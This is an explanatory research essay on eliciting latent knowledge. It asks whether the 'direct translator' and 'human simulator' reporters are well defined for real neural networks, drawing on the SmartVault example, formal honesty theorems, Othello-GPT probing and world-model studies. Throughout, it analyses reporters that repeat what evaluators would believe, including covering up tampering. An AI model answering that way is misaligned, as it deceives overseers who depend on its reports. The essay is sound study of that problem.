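# Is the distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator well defined for real neural networks?

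## The two reporters, and what "well defined" would require

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, set out the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes two ways in which a system trained to answer questions might arrive at its answers. A *direct translator* puts the system's own estimate of the world into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person would reach from the visible evidence. Researchers still use this distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses it to frame a new training method, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*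 (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally.

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the original work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This assumes that both models exist and that one can be mapped to the other. A real neural network may not contain such a model or allow such a mapping, and without them it is unclear what "direct translator" and "human simulator" refer to.

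### The SmartVault

The standard example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and actuators. Together these are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system's core is a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure goes through many action sequences, a model of human judgement rates the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video is rated highest.

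However, different actions can produce a video of a diamond on its pedestal. They may have stopped the thief, or they may have put a fake on the pedestal or left the camera showing a false picture. The rating depends only on the video, so the search does not favor actions that stop the thief. Yet Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly have forecast the video correctly without some internal trace of the tampering. If the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has tampered with it, that tampering must figure somewhere in the computation behind the forecast.

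They propose adding a *reporter*, a second output branch that takes the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and returns an answer. The training examples come from easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is clumsy, and human labellers can tell what happened from the video and the actions. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still answer correctly when the plans become too sophisticated for the labellers to follow.

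### How each reporter arrives at its answer

To make the two possibilities exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Each node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the others. Real networks are messier, and ARC offers the Bayes net only as a test case that a good training method should handle.

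In the vault example, the predictor fixes the nodes for the video so far and for the actions, computes a joint distribution over everything else, and uses that distribution to predict the later video. The labeller also reasons with a Bayes net, but with different nodes. The predictor might have one node for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The labeller has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "abroad".

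The direct translator uses a function to compute each of the person's nodes from the predictor's nodes. Here the function is simple. It searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the person's options covers that location, and answers accordingly. The human simulator takes only the early video, the actions and the predicted later video from the predictor. It runs the person's own inference on them, as though the person had watched the whole recording, and answers from the result.

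Christiano and colleagues also work the definitions out in a setting with much less left vague, Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. People in this imagined world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects that move, flicker or keep still. The predictor holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. Suppose the question is how probable it is that a certain object occupies a certain place at a certain time. Each reporter computes a sum over all the histories:

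- Direct translator: the sum of P(history) × 1 where the history has the object's cell pattern at that place and time, and × 0 where it does not.
- Human simulator: the sum of P(history) × the probability a person would give to the object after seeing that history's cell counts.

Only the second factor differs. For the direct translator, it depends on a lookup that turns each object into its pattern of cells, and in this toy world we stipulate that the lookup is correct.

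In the vault example, suppose the predictor's estimate is accurate. Whether the reporters agree then depends on where the diamond is and what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Is the diamond in the room? | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| Yes | It is gone | "Yes" | "No" | No |
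| No | It is there | "No" | "Yes" | No |
| No | It is gone | "No" | "No" | Yes |

Tampering succeeds when the diamond is gone but a person would still believe it is there. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares this case with an untouched vault that produces an identical video. The human simulator answers "Yes" in both cases because the observations are the same, while the direct translator answers "Yes" only for the untouched vault. A person could also wrongly believe the diamond is gone, for instance if someone hung a picture of an empty pedestal in front of the camera and left the diamond where it was.

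The training set contains only cases the labeller gets right, so both reporters get the same score on it. If labellers do make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and scores better. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this for an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favour any particular agent among those that do equally well on the training cases, it may produce an "evaluation simulator", their generalisation of the human simulator, instead of an honest agent.

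The table would need changing for a predictor that makes mistakes, because a direct translator passes the mistakes on. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful when it gives the actual value of a variable, and honest when it gives the value that is most probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent has observed. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. When the linesmen are wrong, his call is honest but not truthful. A direct translator is honest in this sense.

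Reporters can also give probabilities, which lets us measure the difference between their answers. In one of ARC's examples, the action sequence repeatedly accesses the same location in memory, which looks harmless but can be a first step towards corrupting the camera feed. The predictor assigns 49% to tampering and 1% to a real defence of the diamond, so the diamond has about a 50% chance of looking safe on video. A person who doesn't see why the memory accesses matter would assign 1% to each, and on seeing a safe-looking diamond would consider the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore divides the 50% in half and reports a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports 1%.

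### Four conditions

These definitions are exact for a Bayes net whose nodes come with labels. A trained neural network has a very large number of unlabeled units, and the definitions carry over to it only if four more conditions hold. Each of the main objections to the distinction is that one of these conditions fails. The conditions can hold for one question and fail for another, so a network might have a clear direct translator for the position of a diamond but none for whether a crowd is angry.

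(1) The predictor holds an estimate of the fact. Inputs that determine the fact are not enough. The action sequence may settle where the diamond ends up, and a long enough calculation could derive the answer from it, even if the predictor never computed that answer. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge. One informal sign they give is a feature of the computation that reliably correlates with the fact and lowers the network's error because of that correlation.

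Researchers look for such features with two techniques. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a given quantity from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce on a particular input. In *activation patching*, researchers replace some of the activations with those from another input and see which outputs change. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be recovered from the activations, and patching gives evidence on whether the network uses it.

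There is also some behavioural evidence that capable models have a stable estimate behind their answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a language model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power a single request for a probability recovered. The figure was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones. But outputs alone don't show where in the network the estimate sits, or whether it is about the event itself or about what people would say about the event. Critics who hold that networks have no separable world model, meaning no variables that one could locate and change apart from the rest of the computation, doubt that there is a definite estimate to translate.

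(2) There is a correct mapping from that estimate to the human concept. Mapping coordinates to "in the vault" is easy and would be hard to dispute. But Christiano and colleagues concede that, in general, they cannot specify precisely what the mapping functions should do or say why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the person's net both make good predictions because both correspond to reality, so a correct translation runs from the predictor's nodes to reality and from there to the person's nodes. This depends on what "correspond" means, which nobody in the debate has defined for an arbitrary network.

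Friedl and colleagues openly set aside this difficulty by assuming that the agent's model contains the same variables as the world and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Their theorem therefore concerns agents for which honesty is already defined, and it cannot show that honesty is defined for a given network. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's model of the world, but leave the question open. When the predictor's basic categories don't line up with human ones, the problem is usually called *ontology mismatch*. Some critics go further and argue that several translations may fit a network equally well, with nothing to make any one of them correct.

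(3) The estimate can differ from the network's estimate of what a human would believe. If one internal variable represented both, or if the two never differed on any input, "direct translator" and "human simulator" would be two names for the same reporter. In the memory example they differ because the predictor captures a mechanism that people do not understand. A predictor whose videos contain people will have some model of them, which a reporter could use, but the reporter could also build its own. Christiano and colleagues expect the second case to be harder to prevent.

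People supply the labels for probes, so a probe trained to detect a diamond may instead have found the variable for "a human thinks there is a diamond". Christiano and colleagues raise this possibility even for single neurons. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier work in which researchers found truth-related directions in a network's activations without using labels. Avoiding labels removes one source of the confusion, but somebody still has to test such a direction on cases where people are wrong to tell the two estimates apart. The objection that models and humans share most of their concepts matters here because a network that learned its concepts largely from people may offer few such cases.

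(4) Every reporter falls on one side, or at a definite place between. The two definitions describe ideals, and a trained reporter might match neither, for instance by reasoning with human concepts but better than any human does. Those who see a continuum of reporters can therefore accept that both ideals are clear and still deny that there is an answer to which one a trained reporter is. The definitions also leave open whether to classify a reporter by what it would reply on every possible input or by how it computes its replies. Two reporters might give the same replies on every input but compute them differently. ARC's descriptions fit the second method better, because they say the human simulator needs the predicted observations, whereas the direct translator needs intermediate results that the predictor computes on the way to them.

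## The case that the distinction is clear enough to use

Christiano and colleagues use the distinction to find faults in methods for training reporters. For that purpose, it has to be clear in only one possible predictor, and they do not claim that every trained network meets these four conditions. Friedl and colleagues instead define honesty and simulation mathematically for a whole class of agents. Both defences narrow the question, so their strength depends on how much they leave out.

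### A method that needs only one clear case

ARC's research method is a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training a reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a predictor and a human labeller for which the method might fail. The builder states which reporter the method should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may reply that the case is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the reply fails, the builder has to propose a new method. Christiano and colleagues hope to find either a method that nobody can break on paper or a case that defeats every method they can think of.

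The SmartVault example is one round of this game. The builder proposes training on easy questions, and the breaker supplies a predictor and a labeller with different Bayes nets. The builder wants training to produce the direct translator, and the breaker answers that it could produce the human simulator instead. ARC therefore introduced the terms as names for two reporters that could come out of the same training run, not as a classification of all reporters. The game works even if many other reporters are possible.

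Christiano and colleagues accept the objection that real networks do not run inference on Bayes nets. They expect a trained model to mix rough heuristics, separate models for separate situations, deduction, and algorithms nobody has thought of. But a network could reason about some things with a Bayes net, so a training method meant to work whatever the network learns has to work in that case too. They set this standard because a method that works for human-level AI systems might stop working soon afterwards, with too little time left to find another.

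They also give reasons to think that the simple case is informative about messy ones. A messy predictor would probably use something like inference on a Bayes net for part of its work, and they report finding similar bad reporters in the other simple cases they tried. They add that it would be odd for a method to produce honest reporters for complicated predictors but fail for a tidy one, where an honest reporter is easy to describe. Messiness could still change the scale at which methods start to fail. In an example they call a caricature, a method that worked for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work for messy networks of up to a trillion, because most of a messy network's parameters would not belong to a single model.

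This is a good argument for rejecting training methods. If a method could produce a human simulator for one possible predictor, it isn't guaranteed to produce an honest reporter for every predictor, whether or not other predictors have a clear direct translator. The argument is much less useful to someone who has already trained a network and wants to know what its reporter does, because they need the distinction to apply to that network, which may look nothing like the breaker's example. A method that survived every clear case would raise the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues say they could then look for cases where it isn't even clear what the reporter should do, so they have postponed that question for now.

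### Questions with clear answers

ARC's "narrow" version of ELK also limits the questions to those that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. The breaker wins only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows it is wrong. The model counts as understanding the question if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that would clarify the words.

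ARC considers only clear cases, such as a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the original. It ignores unclear ones, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers may be enough for safety, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

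The restriction can make a question clear even when the predictor lacks the concept. Suppose a predictor describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no category for solid objects, and a person asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the answer should be "yes". If someone has swapped it for a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. The answer depends on why the chair looks the same, which is normally because chairs stay as they are, but in the second case is because someone chose a matching replacement.

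ARC is mainly interested in causal history, in this case whether the footage shows a person because a person is there or because someone has built a good imitation. Causal history also helps with a strawberry that an AI has assembled from scratch. The strawberry clearly did not come from a strawberry plant, even though it may be unclear whether it counts as a strawberry.

Some concepts are too vague even for this. Imagine people who blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that explains it by viruses. Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma caused an ordinary outbreak at a party, since something real produces the pattern people use that word to describe. They would like it to deny that miasma was the cause if someone had poisoned the guests. But they would not count a mistake here against a training method, because the human theory isn't detailed enough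 to support clear statements.

These restrictions give the questions a definite meaning in English. For example, everyone knows what it would take for the diamond to be in the room. However, a question can be clear in English and have no clear counterpart inside a particular network, so ARC also needs a way to decide when a model knows the answer.

### Signs that a model knows better

A reporter passes ARC's test if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer. Christiano and colleagues do not define "know". They list signs that together make a strong case. Suppose that the reporter answers "Yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the room, and the right answer is "No". The signs that it knew better are roughly these:

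- The question is clearly about something in the world, and the two answers are very different.
- That thing has observable effects, and the labeller roughly understands them.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and it answers correctly in cases where people can work out the truth.
- The fact matters to the AI's task, because the best prediction depends on it.
- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this correlation causes the AI to achieve a lower loss, the measure of error that training reduces.
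- On this particular input, and because of the same feature, the AI's prediction scores much better in the real world than it would if "Yes" were the better answer.

The case depends mostly on the fifth sign, which is the basis for the first of the four conditions. Researchers can test for this sign with probes and activation patching.

The sixth sign is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the thief has left a perfect fake. The video would look the same if the original had never moved, so predicting a diamond scores equally well either way. By this test, the network gains nothing on this input from tracking the original. It does gain from tracking the fake, because if the thief had left nothing, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal and a prediction of a diamond would have scored badly. The result therefore depends heavily on which alternative we compare with the real world,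 and ARC leaves that open. The signs are not necessary conditions, so a missing one does not prove that the network is ignorant. Still, they fit questions about why the video looks as it does better than questions about an object that no longer affects the video.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a model could show all these signs and still not really know the answer, and they leave the final decision to human judgement. In a later forum reply to a critic who had proposed definitions of knowledge, one of the report's authors explained that ARC wanted to say a model knows a value only when it behaves differently depending on that value to get a lower loss. The author wrote that this notion "definitely isn't well-defined" and that it is the main way in which ELK itself isn't well defined.

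The admission is about knowledge, but it also affects the direct translator, which has nothing definite to report if it is unclear whether the predictor has an estimate. The same author thought researchers could work on obvious cases for now, but saw a problem for arguments that ELK is impossible, because they very often depend on murky cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows.

### Both reporters as short programs

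Under ARC's rules, the players should always be able to make a counterexample more precise if someone asks. Christiano and colleagues go furthest in doing this in their Game of Life example. In this game, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor has learned these rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, deletes the histories whose cell counts conflict with the counts observed so far, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. To make a prediction, it draws one of the remaining histories at random and reads off the later counts.

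The people in this world reason about objects in a similar way. The kinds of object they recognize include a still object of four cells, an object of five cells that moves diagonally (a glider), and two catch-all kinds, "active" and "stable", for patterns that confuse them. They also know some regularities, such as that an active region turns stable on 10% of steps and emits a glider on 2%.

Each reporter is then a program of about ten lines that computes its weighted sum over the histories. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The predictor gives 20% probability to histories with a real glider and 80% to histories in which other cells happen to produce the same counts. A person who saw those counts would be 95% sure there was a glider.

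- Direct translator: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 20%.
- Human simulator: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 95%.

The programs are also precise enough for ARC to work out which one training might favour. The direct translator has to store the complete cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator has to store rules for how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that these grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the human simulator could be the shorter program, and a training method biased towards short programs would select it. They make a similar argument about running time, because the direct translator has to check every cell in a pattern to find it, while the computation needed for human inference grows more slowly if people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger.

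Even in this toy world, the definitions are less exact for questions about catch-all kinds of object, such as active regions. The direct translator's lookup is supposed to return a pattern of cells for each object, which is simple for a glider. But active regions vary in size and change at random, so no single pattern corresponds to them. Yet one of ARC's sample questions is whether a certain cell is active at a certain time. We could write a rule that covers everything people would call active, but then the direct translator would depend on what people would say, which is how the human simulator works.

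### Honesty and simulation as mathematical definitions

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables influence which. The variables can be chance events, an agent's decisions, or the scores that the agent tries to maximise. The arrows leading into a decision show what the agent observes when it decides. In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives a question along with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The question may be about sunshine, which neither the AI nor its developers have measured, so the developers cannot make the training score depend directly on sunshine.

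The framework has two diagrams, one for the world as it is and one for the agent's beliefs. P stands for probabilities in the first and B for probabilities in the second. The agent observes x and is asked for the value of a variable Y. The evaluator who marks its answers observes z.

- An answer y is honest if B(Y = y | x) ≥ B(Y = y′ | x) for every other value y′.
- An evaluation simulator gives an answer y such that P(Y = y | z) ≥ P(Y = y′ | z) for every other value y′.

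An honest agent therefore gives its own best guess, and an evaluation simulator gives the evaluator's. In the second formula, the evaluator is unrealistically good because it reasons with the true model and can be wrong only when it lacks information. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the evaluator its own model. ARC's example of the suspicious memory accesses needs that extension, since the labeller sees the accesses but does not understand them. In the proofs, the evaluator's verdict is another variable, E, which can be wrong for any reason.

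Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest answers are also true. Suppose the agent's observations always determine Y, so that for every x that can occur there is one value y with P(Y = y | x) = 1. Let δ be an upper bound on how far the agent's expected score can fall short of the best possible score, however the environment changes. Two of the co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, had already proved that the agent's model must approach the true one as δ shrinks, so B(Y = y | x) ≥ 1 − cδ for some constant c. When cδ is less than ½, the agent's best guess must be the true value, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The result holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its score and the best policy depends on the circumstances.

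Theorem 5.1 deals with an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training. This means that for at least one training question, the evaluator's most probable answer (the y that maximises P(E = y | x)) differs from the answer most likely to be true (the y that maximises P(Y = y | x)). Agents are scored on agreement with E, so every optimal agent gives the evaluator's most probable answer and is therefore an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If a labeller sometimes pressed the wrong button by accident, the truth would still be the most probable verdict, and an agent would do best by giving it.

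Theorem 5.2, mentioned earlier, covers an evaluator whose mistakes all lie outside training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. All the training labels are right, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. The proof compares a scoring rule that rewards the most probable value of Y with one that rewards agreement with E. Both rules reward the same answers in training, so an agent that follows the second rule everywhere gets a perfect training score but repeats the engineer's mistakes on the deceptive code. An indifferent training method may therefore produce this agent.

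This conclusion is weaker than the word "impossibility" in the paper's title suggests. The theorem does not rule out a method that favours honest agents for some other reason, such as simplicity or speed. ARC's builders are looking for such a method.

### What the theorems take for granted

The last theorem follows in a few steps once there are two different agents that do equally well in training. To judge whether the distinction is well defined, we need reasons to believe that both agents exist and that they differ. We can compare the formal version and the Game of Life example with the four conditions.

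| Condition | Game of Life example | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor holds an estimate of the fact | Assumed: the predictor holds an explicit distribution over histories | Assumed: every agent has its own causal model |
| There is a correct mapping to the human concept | Assumed for objects with a fixed cell pattern | Assumed: the agent's model and the world have the same variables |
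| The estimate can differ from what a human would believe | True, because different histories can produce the same counts | A premise: the evaluator would make mistakes outside training |
| Every reporter has a definite place | Not needed: the example compares only two programs | Not needed: agents that are optimal in training may do anything elsewhere |

The assumption about mapping simplifies the problem the most. In the formal version, every variable has a unique name and questions use those names, so translation only requires looking up the name. A reporter in the vault has to get from points in space to "in the thief's bag", but the formal version has no such step.

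The third condition holds up better because it requires only that the evaluator would be wrong somewhere. But the result depends on the kind of answer we ask for. Friedl and colleagues point out that a question about Y might ask for a probability, an expected value or a best guess, and they choose the best guess. In the memory example, the direct translator gives a 1% chance that the diamond is safe and the human simulator gives 25%. If each has to state its best guess, both give the same answer, that the diamond is not safe.

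Friedl and colleagues also define an agent by the policy it would follow in each possible environment, so two agents that always give the same replies count as the same agent, even if they compute those replies differently. ARC had left this question open. A reporter that arrived at honest answers by an unusual method would be honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, but it might fit neither of ARC's descriptions.

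Richens and Everitt's theorem gives some support for the first condition. It shows that an agent must have learned an almost correct causal model if it does almost as well as possible under every change in its environment. That is a far stronger requirement than doing well in training. Richens and Everitt also infer the model from the agent's behaviour, so the theorem does not show which activations hold the model or whether anyone could separate them from the rest of the network.

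## The objection that networks have no separable world model

A direct translator needs an estimate to translate, and a predictor might not have one. The SmartVault's predictor could forecast the camera footage with thousands of local rules. One rule might copy the pedestal from the previous frame if nothing near it has moved, and another might darken the picture after a command to turn off the lights. With enough rules, the forecasts could be good even if no part of the network represented the diamond's location. The predictor would then have no estimate of whether the diamond is in the room, so there would be nothing to put into human terms and no direct translator to define.

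The objection applies only to the direct translator. A human simulator starts from the predicted footage, so it can exist however the predictor works. If the objection is right, training can still produce a human simulator, which ARC fears, but not the direct translator it wants.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a world model is defined by its function. On this view, a network's internal state counts as a world model if it summarises more than the current observation, changes over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflects the consequences of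 actions. Kim adds that a good internal state keeps what its purpose requires and discards the rest. So a network could have a world model in this sense that leaves out the diamond, if its forecasts did not depend on the diamond.

### Three versions of the objection

Someone who says that a network has no separable world model could mean any of three things.

| Claim | In the vault | Consequence for the direct translator |
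|---|---|---|
| No model | Rules about pixels produce the forecast | There is nothing to translate |
| Fragmented model | One part of the network tracks the diamond by day and another by night, and they disagree at dusk | There are several local translators, and no single answer where the parts disagree |
| Inseparable model | The same activations carry the diamond's location and the lighting, mixed differently on different inputs | There is a right answer, but a reporter may have to redo much of the predictor's work to find it |

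Only the no-model claim makes the term "direct translator" meaningless. If the world model is fragmented, the term has a meaning on some inputs but not others. Inseparability is mostly a practical problem, because the predictor still has an estimate, but a direct translator becomes harder to train and recognise. ARC's fifth sign of knowledge is a feature that tracks the fact and lowers the network's loss. Such a feature could not exist if the no-model claim were true, but it could exist in a fragment of a model.

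### The Othello studies

The best-known evidence against the no-model claim comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. It received only the names of the squares, with no rules and no indication that there was a board. After it was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

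Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on 1.7% at the best point in the network, but on about 26% in an untrained network. This comparison matters because a powerful probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves.

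To test whether Othello-GPT used the board state that the probe decoded, the researchers altered the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Rules tied to familiar sequences of moves would be unlikely to work on boards that cannot occur.

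The alteration did not last if the researchers made it in only one layer, because the next layer could recompute the square from the moves and restore the original disc. They got the best results by repeating the change in five successive layers. The board is separable in the sense that researchers can find and change it, but they have to do so in several places.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc on the board as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could then flip a disc by adding a fixed direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors on average. The board had seemed hard to isolate because earlier linear probes used the wrong categories. A failed attempt to isolate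 a variable is therefore weak evidence that it can't be isolated.

The same study also gives evidence that Othello-GPT relies partly on heuristics. If the network worked out the legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often towards the end. They suggest that the network may use simpler rules late in the game, such as checking whether the current player's discs surround an empty square. Yet when they altered the network's internal board in 1,000 endgame positions, its predictions still followed the altered board, with 0.112 errors on average. Othello-GPT therefore seems to have both an internal board and some shortcuts. A reporter that read this board would be translating a real estimate,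 but that estimate explains only part of the network's predictions.

Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the moves fully determine the board and a short program can compute it. A person who followed the moves would arrive at the same board, so a direct translator and a human simulator would give identical answers. The studies show that a network trained only to predict can hold a definite estimate of a hidden state, but not that such an estimate can differ from a human's.

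### Good performance with a poor model

The Othello experiments tested a network on the one task it had learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, object that single-task tests don't capture how people use foundation models, which are large pretrained networks adapted to new tasks. They propose an "inductive bias probe", which examines how a network generalises from a few examples. A researcher picks a candidate world model, generates small artificial datasets consistent with it, fits the network to each one, and checks whether the functions it learns depend on the states of that world. In Othello, two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If the answers in a new task depend only on the board, a network that has learned about boards should give the same answer for both sequences, while a network that relies on patterns of moves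 may not.

This is very close to what ARC needs from a reporter, which must extrapolate from easy cases based on where the diamond is. But a network could fail the test and still compute the diamond's location, because the test measures what the network most readily builds on when it learns something new. Failure would be better evidence that training will miss the direct translator than that none exists.

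Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give a more general reason to doubt that networks have a separable world model. They challenge the belief that representations improve as networks grow. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are *fractured*, with several redundant functions where one would suffice, and *entangled*, so that behaviours that should be independent affect each other in odd ways. In the vault, one function might track the diamond while it is behind glass and another while it is in someone's hand. The network's model of the diamond would then be fragmented, and entanglement would also make it hard to separate.

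Such faults are hard to detect from a network's outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can match on every observation and still disagree under intervention. One predictor might have a single variable for the diamond, while another has two that agree on all ordinary footage. Their forecasts would be the same until something changed only one of the two. The hypothesis may not hold for every network or every fact. In Othello-GPT, a single set of directions was enough to read the board almost perfectly, although the endgame shortcuts look like redundancy.

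Researchers also want a world model to stay accurate as the world changes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of the world that is ideally a homomorphism, which roughly means that changes in the internal state match changes in the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turned a similar idea into a test. They studied systems that engineers had built to contain a world model. Each has an encoder, which turns observations into an internal state, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next internal state from the current one and an action. They call the model *faithful* if it meets two conditions:

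- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a. Here f is the true dynamics, f̂ is the learned dynamics, and r turns states of the world into internal states. Predicting from an encoded state has to give the same result as letting the world change and encoding what happened.
- Different states of the world always have different internal states.

The test of the first condition has the system predict its own internal states several steps ahead without any new observations. The score, latent rollout consistency (LRC), is the share of the variation in the actual states that these predictions explain. A faithful model scores 100%. To test the second condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained probes to read positions and velocities.

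The experiments tested three systems on a pendulum, a pole attached to a moving cart, and a two-jointed arm. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn partly from rewards. The third, LeWM, learns only to predict its own internal states and uses a separate planner to choose actions. The table gives some of the results for the pole and cart. The last column gives the error of a velocity probe as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled values, so 100% means the velocity probe did no better than the control.

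| System | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Full physical state | 97.4% | 878 | 1.18% |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and the true velocities | 79.5% | 865 | 1.81% |
| LeWM | Full physical state | 100.0% | 757 | 0.73% |
| LeWM | Three images | 96.7% | 151 | 10.16% |
| LeWM | One image | 79.4% | 171 | 130.39% |

TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward with one image and the velocities as with the full state, although its LRC fell to 5% after 30 steps. It therefore solved the task without an accurate long-range model, at least in the component meant to hold one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the parts of such systems that choose actions and estimate rewards may contain some of the missing knowledge. By contrast, LeWM with one image predicted its internal states fairly well, but a probe found no information about velocity in them. A system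 can therefore predict its own internal states consistently even when they leave out part of the world.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also ran a simulated test. They started with a perfect copy of the physical state and the true dynamics, then added noise to the dynamics. Probes could still read the state perfectly, but the reward fell. A successful probe for the diamond's current location would therefore not show that the predictor can keep track of the diamond as the plan unfolds.

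These results are evidence against the assumption that success requires an accurate model, but they give little support to the claim that networks have no separable world model. Across the three tasks, probes read positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions and velocities with errors of 3–22%, so even unfaithful models usually contained definite estimates of many facts. A direct translator also needs much less than a faithful model. To answer a question about the diamond, it needs an estimate of the diamond, not of everything in the vault. The vault's predictor also learns from prediction errors, so it has less opportunity than TD-MPC2 to succeed by a shortcut. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples from simple, deterministic tasks and don't claim that all such systems fail in the same way.

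### The argument that capable systems must have a model

Experiments can only show what particular networks contain, but two theorems support the more general reply that any system that performs well enough in enough situations must have learned a model of its environment.

Friedl and colleagues relied on the earlier of these theorems, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). It covers tasks such as prediction, where the answer affects only the score and the best answer depends on the circumstances. The system must do almost as well as possible after any "local intervention", which changes one variable in a way that does not depend on the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The system must also do so under random mixtures of these interventions, although it may be told which mixture applies.

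The proof recovers the model by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose a predictor has to bet on whether a diamond will appear on the screen, and we want to know the probability p that one appears without interference. We tell the predictor that, with probability q, someone will force the screen to show a diamond. The chance of seeing one is now q + (1 − q)p, so the best bet changes from "no" to "yes" when this passes 50%. If the predictor changes its bet at q = 37.5%, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so we learn that p is 20% without looking inside the predictor.

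By running many such tests on different variables, Richens and Everitt recover the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the score. This works for almost all environments that meet the assumptions. If the system falls slightly short of the best possible score, the recovered probabilities are only approximate, and weak causal links may be lost. The theorem doesn't cover facts that have no influence on the score, such as the location of a stolen diamond that no longer affects the footage.

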